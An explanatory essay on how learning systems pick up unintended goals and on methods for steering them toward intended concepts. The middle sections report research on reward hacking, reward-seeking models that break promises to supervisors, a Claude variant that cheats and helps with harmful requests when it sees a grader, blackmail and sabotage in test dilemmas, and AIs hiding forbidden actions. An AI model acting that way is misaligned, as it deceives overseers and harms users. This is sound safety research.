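If three objects have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose the first over the second, and the second over the third, 73% of the time each, and the first over the third 88% of the time. No set of scores could fit an agent that preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Brown and Young calculated each agent's scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object it would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

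Describing the agents as having goals is useful here because 24 numbers summarise 276 separate observations and predict choices nobody has yet observed. This doesn't show that the agents plan or want anything, since a simple attraction of varying strength to certain shapes and colours would give the same result. Each agent had a ranking of everything it might meet, rather than a single goal.

Shape usually influenced the ranking more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. This pattern may be particular to these agents. Colour mattered more to an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

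Agents also still valued the features of their first goal after a second round of training that did not involve those features. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it valued the second goal's new feature less than it otherwise would have. Brown and Young compare this last effect to gradient starvation.

### Predicting an agent's preferences from its training

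Brown and Young then tried to predict these rankings from the training sequence alone. They call their method *latent policy gradients*. It replaces an agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, *w*, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them. An object's value is

*v* = *φ* · *Sw*,

where *φ* lists the object's features and *S* is a table that records how strongly each feature affects learning and which features the agent tends to confuse. The higher the value, the likelier the agent is to go to the object. The simulated training raises the value of the goal until it reaches a ceiling, 1/*τ*. A round of training on a goal with features *φ* therefore changes the numbers to approximately

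*w* + (1/*τ* − *v*) × *S*ᵀ*φ* / |*S*ᵀ*φ*|².

The term in brackets is how far the goal's value still falls short of the ceiling, and the rest of the formula divides that amount among the features.

As a simple case, suppose all features are equally strong, the agent never confuses them, everything starts at 0 and the ceiling is 4. The agent trains first on a red cross and then on a black cross.

| | Red | Black | Cross | Value of a red cross | Value of a black cross |
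|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on the red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| After training on the black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

When the second round begins, the black cross already has a value of 2 because it is a cross. It needs only 2 more points, so black and cross get 1 each. Without the first round, black would have got 2. Red keeps its 2 points because nothing in the second round lowers them. The agent therefore chooses the red cross over the black cross, its most recent goal, about 73% of the time. If it had trained in the opposite order, it would prefer the black cross.

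The same formula can express the influence of shape. If shapes were twice as strong as colours in *S*, a first round of training on the red cross would give 3.2 of the 4 points to the cross and 0.8 to red.

Brown and Young fitted the method to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. All the agents shared the same 57 adjustable settings. The method predicted preferences better than the simpler versions they tried, including one that used only the last round of training. After fitting it to agents with one round of training, they could also predict the preferences of agents with two.

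However, a version that ignored the order of the rounds did almost as well as the full method, so order mattered less overall than the example suggests. Brown and Young used one network design and one training algorithm, and trained only one agent per sequence. They hope to apply the approach to language models, which also go through several rounds of training, but nobody knows whether a language model's preferences can be broken down into a few features.

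### The answer is always A

Language models can also learn a proxy from rewards that are all correct. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 school mathematics problems, rewritten as multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always option A. Solving the problem and simply choosing A therefore earned the same reward on every question. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models with the answers in random positions. They tested the models on 135 new questions, also with the answers in random positions.

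Copies of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights got about 67% of the test right when trained with the correct answer in random positions. Copies trained with the answer always at A got about 26%, roughly what guessing would give, and chose A 99% of the time. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the same change in training lowered accuracy from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems even after training with the answer always at A.

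Some of the affected models could still do the mathematics. Their written reasoning often reached the right number just before they chose the wrong option. Mishra and colleagues measured this with a program that checked whether the last number in the reasoning was correct, and separately with a second language model that judged whether the reasoning supported the right solution. The table gives the share of all test questions where the reasoning was sound but the choice was wrong.

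| Model | Random positions in training (model's judgement) | Always A in training (model's judgement) | Always A in training (number check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 11.4% | 42.7% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 5.7% | 65.9% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.5% | 5.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.2% | 29.1% | 15.6% |

The two measures differ a lot, so the exact rates are uncertain, but both rose sharply in three of these four models. The training schedule may have contributed. The models were trained first to answer with only a letter, then to answer before reasoning, and finally to reason before answering, so they had already practised choosing an option without reasoning.

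The tendency to choose A also appeared in other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and logic, the smaller Qwen model's rate of choosing A rose from 27% to 77%. On one question that offered a harmful option and an honest one, it chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that option was A and never when it was B. This is only one question, but swapping the options shows that the model chose by position rather than content. Another 200 steps of training with random positions removed the tendency in some models, but two of the three copies of the smaller Qwen model still chose A on about 84% of the questions in other subjects.

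This fits Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation, because the model kept the skill but did not use it. Still, "choose A" is barely a goal, because it requires the same action each time, whereas the CoinRun agent had to find a different route to the end of every level.

### Seeking reward

Shuffling the options exposes the proxy goal "choose A", but another proxy goal fits every training task, however varied the tasks are. During reinforcement learning, a *grader*, usually an automatic process, scores a language model's outputs, and the model could aim for whatever the grader rewards. Like the weather reporter that learned to predict its evaluator's guess, such a model scores as well as one with the intended goal when the grader is right, and better when the grader makes a predictable mistake.

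*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that has only learned habits that earn high reward does not count. Reward-seeking can't be detected while the grader and the developers agree, so Højmark and colleagues made models believe that the two disagreed.

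Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The second read that the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership values finishing the task at all costs. Both copies then did the same task, which they could finish only by breaking a promise to their supervisor. If the model follows the grader, the first copy should break its promise more often. If it follows the leadership, the second copy should, and if it gives them equal weight, both copies should break the promise equally often.

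The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but many of the invented preferences were implausible, and a capable model might have recognised the statement as a test. In some cases, models did reason this way and chose what they thought the testers wanted.

The main experiments used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. These are the rates at which two of them broke the promise:

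| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late copy broke the promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table. It presumably already expected that finishing the task would be rewarded, and the documents that contradicted this changed its behaviour. The choice was often explicit in its written reasoning.

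A second set of tests used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader over other authorities as the run went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, which suggests that the models had not simply become more responsive to documents of any kind. In another experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on its tasks raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

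This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but not that it always does. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. One negative result on a different model doesn't refute the finding for o3, which may have had much more training of the relevant kind. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on some kinds of task and not others.

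An experiment at Anthropic suggests how narrow a wrong goal can be. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2026 study by Qi and colleagues, who trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find. The model cheated freely on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere, for example when a user asked for help with a terrorist plot. It complied with such requests only when the prompt said that someone would grade the answer and the grader was clearly visible. Training on insecure code had made other models harmful on unrelated questions, but this model's bad behaviour depended on signs that it was being graded.

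### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

More varied training helped the CoinRun agent because it exposed the difference between the coin and the end of the level, but it may make reward-seeking more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

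Varied training can favour a general reward-seeking strategy over tricks that work on only one kind of task, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 tasks, and each kind of task has its own trick that earns full reward. On 1% of tasks, the model instead works out what the grader will reward and does that, which also earns full reward. With 10 kinds of task, training reinforces each trick about 1,000 times and the general strategy about 100 times. With 1,000 kinds, it reinforces each trick only about 10 times, but still reinforces the general strategy about 100 times. This calculation ignores the fact that reinforcing a strategy makes it more common, so that it is then reinforced more often. *Physics of RL* studies an earlier toy model of this kind, in which reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough.

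However, the calculation does not favour reward-seeking over the intended goal, because "do what the developers want" is also a general strategy, and training would reinforce it just as widely wherever the grader is right. Other unintended goals have the same advantage. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of a family of simple motives that do as well as possible in training, and not an especially likely one. Variety in training works against narrow tricks, but which general goal the model learns depends on how common each is in the model when training starts and how often the grader is wrong.

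## What makes a model more likely to learn the intended concept?

To make a model more likely to learn the intended concept, people have to add something that counts against the other concepts that fit the training data. The simplest addition is a label on an input for which the intended concept and another concept imply different labels. More data of the same kind cannot rule out a shortcut that is always right in training, and more varied tasks can favour reward-seeking as much as the intended goal.

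### Labels where the fitting concepts disagree

A yes/no label rules out every concept that would label its input differently. The most useful input splits the remaining concepts evenly, so either label halves their number. Narrowing 64 concepts to one can therefore take six labels even with well-chosen inputs, and narrowing a million to one can take 20.

Choosing carefully which inputs to label makes no difference in the earlier example with 64 fitting concepts, because someone has to label all six remaining inputs anyway. It helps only a learner that has already ruled out most concepts. Six conjunctions fit Aldo's four days, and three more well-chosen labels are always enough to find the right one. A warm, sunny day with a light wind shows whether wind matters. A cold, sunny, windy day shows whether sun is enough without warmth, and a warm, cloudy, windy day shows whether warmth is enough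 without sun. Labelling random days would usually take more labels, because the six conjunctions agree on many days.

Mitchell's program can list the concepts that fit its examples, but ordinary training gives a neural network only one. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained a network to produce several. Their method, DivDis, needs labelled pictures and unlabelled ones from the setting where people will use the classifier. One network computes a representation of each picture, and two or more small classifiers, called heads, each turn it into an answer. Training fits every head to the labels and penalises the heads when their answers on the unlabelled pictures are statistically related.

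Suppose the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. Rewarding the heads for disagreeing as often as possible would not work well, because one head could simply give the opposite of the other's answer on every unlabelled picture while relying on the same feature. DivDis instead penalises the *mutual information* between two heads' answers *a* and *b*,

Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) × log₂ [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) ],

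which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. If half the unlabelled pictures show cows, two identical heads that recognise the animal share 1 bit, and so do two opposite ones. If both animals appear equally often on both backgrounds, a head that recognises the animal and a head that recognises the background share 0 bits, so the penalty favours that pair.

The program then picks the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, and a person labels a few of them. One labelled picture of a cow on sand is enough to choose between a head that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background. People can also choose a head without any new labels by checking which part of a picture each one relies on.

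Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds with all the exceptions removed, so that the background predicted every training label. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, while two networks trained separately reached only 36.0%, even when the researchers chose between them in the same way. Retraining a network from a different start is evidently a poor way to find a different concept when one feature is much easier to learn. In tests with complete shortcuts like this one, DivDis did better with 4 labels from the new setting than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

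DivDis roughly doubles the computation in each training step, but its need for suitable unlabelled data is the larger limitation. If 90% of the unlabelled animals still stood on their usual background, a perfect animal classifier and a perfect background classifier would share 0.53 bits of information, and the penalty would push the heads away from both. This may partly explain its poor result on the celebrity faces, where hair colour and sex remain correlated. Its worst-group accuracy there was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for an earlier method whose settings the researchers had tuned using labels for the rare groups.

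Pagliardini and colleagues proposed a method similar to DivDis in the same year, but theirs trains the classifiers one after another instead of together. Neither method helps if every classifier has missed the intended concept, or if the person supplying the extra labels gets them wrong, as the engineer did with subtle flaws in code.

### Labels for the steps in between

Some systems recognise several things and then apply a known rule to them. For example, a network might read two handwritten digits, and a program might then add them. If the training labels give only the sum, the network can misread the digits and still get every sum right. Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*.

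Suppose the training pairs are 2 with 8, 4 with 8, and 4 with 6, labelled with their sums, 10, 12 and 10. A network that reads 2 as 3, 4 as 5, 6 as 5 and 8 as 7 gets all three sums right. Its error shows up only on a new pair, such as 2 with 4, for which it gives 8 instead of 6. Seven readings, including the correct one, fit the training labels. A label for any one of the four digits would fix the reading of all four, and so would a pair of 8s labelled 16.

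Better pairs are not always available. A 4 × 4 Sudoku board is valid if each row, column and corner block contains the digits 1 to 4 once. Exchanging all the 1s and 2s never changes whether a board is valid, and neither does any other renaming of the digits. All 24 ways to rename the four digits therefore fit the labels "valid" and "invalid" equally well, however many boards are labelled.

Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, gave a network one labelled image of each digit and altered copies of it. The average representation of these images is the digit's prototype, and the network identifies a new digit by its distance from each prototype. For a pair of images labelled with the sum 10, the training program weights the digit pairs that add up to 10 by how closely they resemble the images, then trains the network to match those weights.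 If the prototypes make "3 and 7" 30% likely and "8 and 2" 12% likely, and the other pairs that add up to 10 are negligible, the weights are about 71% and 29%.

They compared this with a method that had no labelled digits and with an older method that also used one labelled image per digit. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Digits right, sums task | Sums right | Digits right, Sudoku | Boards right |
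|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labelled digits | 27.3% | 5.1% | 31.8% | 75.8% |
| One per digit, older method | 85.4% | 73.8% | 98.8% | 91.2% |
| One per digit, new method | 96.4% | 93.0% | 98.6% | 89.8% |

In the sums task, each training pair had two even digits or two odd ones, while each test pair had one even and one odd, so a misreading that worked in training usually failed in testing. The Sudoku test boards resembled the training boards, and the network without labelled digits still judged three quarters of them correctly. Its score gave little sign that it was misreading most of the digits.

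With one image per digit, some runs of the older method still learned shortcuts, so its accuracy on sums varied by about 30 percentage points between runs (one standard deviation). The new method's accuracy still varied by about 12 points. Both methods require someone to know the intermediate concepts and the rule that connects them to the label, and to supply a clear example of each concept. This is easy for digits but would be harder for a diagnosis that doctors reach without being able to list the signs they used.

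### Training on the worst case

An agent's training can also search for distinguishing situations by itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward over its training levels, so levels that are rare hardly affect the result. *Minimax-regret* training tries instead to do as well as possible on the level where the agent falls furthest short. The *regret* on a level is

best possible score − agent's score,

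and the training program looks for the agent whose largest regret on any level is smallest.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves one theorem about each kind of training. Suppose every score lies between 0 and 1, and let *α* be the share of training levels on which the proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different behaviour. An agent that pursues the proxy goal loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average shortfall is at most *α*. Real training only gets within some distance *ε* of the best average, so this agent can count as fully trained if *α* is no larger than *ε*.

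That agent can do badly after training. Suppose a share *β* of the levels it then meets are distinguishing, and pursuing the proxy goal can lower its score by more than *C* on each. By the theorem, some agent within *ε* of the best training average will fall short by more than *βC*. For example, if 1% of training levels and 90% of later levels are distinguishing, *ε* is 2% and *C* is 0.5, the shortfall exceeds 0.45. This shows only that the failure is possible, because the theorem does not model which of the acceptable agents training tends to find.

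The agent can observe which level it is on, so an ideal agent has no regret on any level, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. By the theorem for minimax regret, if training gets within *ε* of this minimum, the agent's regret is at most *ε* on every level. Its average regret is then also at most *ε*, however common each level becomes after training.

Training for the highest worst-case score would not give the same guarantee. If the cheese in some maze is behind a solid wall, every agent scores 0 there, so the worst-case score stays at 0 whatever the agent does elsewhere. Regret avoids this problem because no agent could have done better in that maze, so regret there is 0.

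In the experiments, a mouse moved through small mazes in three games. The cheese was usually in a corner in one game and on a dish in another, and the third used keys and chests. For ordinary training to produce the intended behaviour, about 10% of training levels had to be distinguishing in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. The regret-based methods estimated the agent's regret on many levels and trained it more often on the levels with the highest estimates. In the corner game, all of these methods worked when 1% of training levels were distinguishing. The best method also made small changes to high-regret levels and used a program that calculated the highest possible score. It worked in all three games even when only 1 training level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

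These methods fail when distinguishing levels are so rare that the search never finds one and can't create one by changing other levels. They also depend on a good estimate of regret. Outside simple games, no program can calculate the best possible score, so the practical versions instead used the highest score the agent had achieved on that level. Suppose an agent always wastes time on keys and opens only one of three chests. Its highest score and its usual score are both 1, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 2. In the game with keys and chests, the method that changed levels did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate.

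The guarantee also assumes that the reward is right on every level, including the strangest ones. This is a serious weakness, because a search for high regret would also find levels where the reward is wrong. On those levels, an agent that did what people intended would appear to have high regret, and training would focus on changing that behaviour.

### Reasons as well as cases

Developers can't generate every ethical situation a language model might meet, so they need what it learns from their examples to carry over to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They tested Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to reach its goal. They then fine-tuned it on different kinds of examples.

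| Training examples | Amount of text | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Declining in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Declining, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Every example in the second row showed an assistant behaving well in a situation much like the test, yet the rate fell by only a third. These examples fit both "act with integrity" and the narrower "ignore this kind of opportunity". If an answer includes its reasons, the model has to learn to predict those too, which may make it more likely to learn the broader concept.

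The advice examples are the most interesting because a person faces the dilemma and the model only comments on it. The format alone did not produce the improvement. Late in the preparation of the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%. On a broader automated audit, the advice data also gave better results than the much larger sets of similar dilemmas.

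In the earlier tests with artificial concepts, a model trained only to state rules could not apply them to new cases, but here, training on advice changed how the model acted as an agent. This may be because Claude already knew how to apply ideas such as honesty and needed only to learn when they mattered. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why several of their methods work.

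They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well, none of them designed around the test dilemmas. In one experiment, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But the trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Claude Sonnet 4 had also behaved worse when the AI in a dilemma had a name other than Claude. Both results suggest that a model can learn "Claude has these values" without fully learning to act on them itself.

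*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written at the same company in December, seven months after the other study, is less favourable. Lindsey judged that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update mentions that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

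More encouragingly, in Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents designed training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

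These findings are compatible, because all ten problems already had good public tests, while Lindsey's judgement covers behaviour that developers may not have thought to test. That judgement is a general assessment rather than an experiment, but it should be taken seriously. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so the methods had evidently not solved the problem by December. Training on reasons seems to make good behaviour generalise further than training on cases alone, but nobody knows how far. It also requires developers to write down principles they are willing to defend. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect it to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating.

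### Asking people again

Even a model that has learned the intended concept may later need a new one. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of death. Before the 20th century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart always went with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. A police robot using that definition today would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Medicine has separated features that used to occur together, a change the paper calls *model splintering*. *Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept to the new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

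Three yes/no signs of death can occur in eight combinations. If people had only ever seen cases with all three signs or none, their judgements didn't cover the other six combinations, so 2⁶ = 64 definitions of death fitted those judgements. Some of the six combinations may never occur, but heart surgery made at least one of them common.

Labels collected before heart surgery existed could not have included such a patient, so Franklin and colleagues argue that systems must keep learning after people start using them. They also recommend regular testing on data unlike the training data. This requires continuing work from people. If a system handles 10,000 cases a day and its candidate concepts disagree on 1% of them, people have to answer 100 questions a day. Training on the answers may also change the system's behaviour in cases nobody asked about, as fine-tuning often does.

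A harder problem is that a person's concept may not assign every possible input to a category, as a concept in the machine learning sense does. A doctor in 1850 could have labelled every death correctly and still have had no settled view on whether a patient was dead if a surgeon had stopped the patient's heart and would restart it an hour later. In that case, none of the 64 definitions was the intended concept, so no method could have found the right one, even by examining the doctor's mind as well as the labels.

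This differs from the diamond in the vault, which is either there or not, whatever people believe. When a concept is unsettled, people asked about a new case have to decide whether the concept covers it. Franklin and colleagues compare concept extrapolation to how parliaments often have to clarify a legal term when new situations arise. Different people may decide differently, and the same person's answer may depend on the wording of the question. A capable system that chose the wording could influence the concept it was supposed to learn.

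Preserving as much of a concept's meaning as possible does not always determine how to redefine it, because a concept can have several uses. People use "dead" to decide when to stop treatment, when to allow organ donation and when heirs may inherit, and the best new definition for one purpose may not suit the others. Someone then has to choose one definition or replace the old concept with several new ones.

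Most training sets allow only "yes" or "no", so a person who has no settled view must still pick one, and the learner treats that choice as a fact about the intended concept. Letting people label such cases "undecided" would help by keeping these guesses out of the training labels, but an agent that has to act before people have decided would still need some other way to choose.
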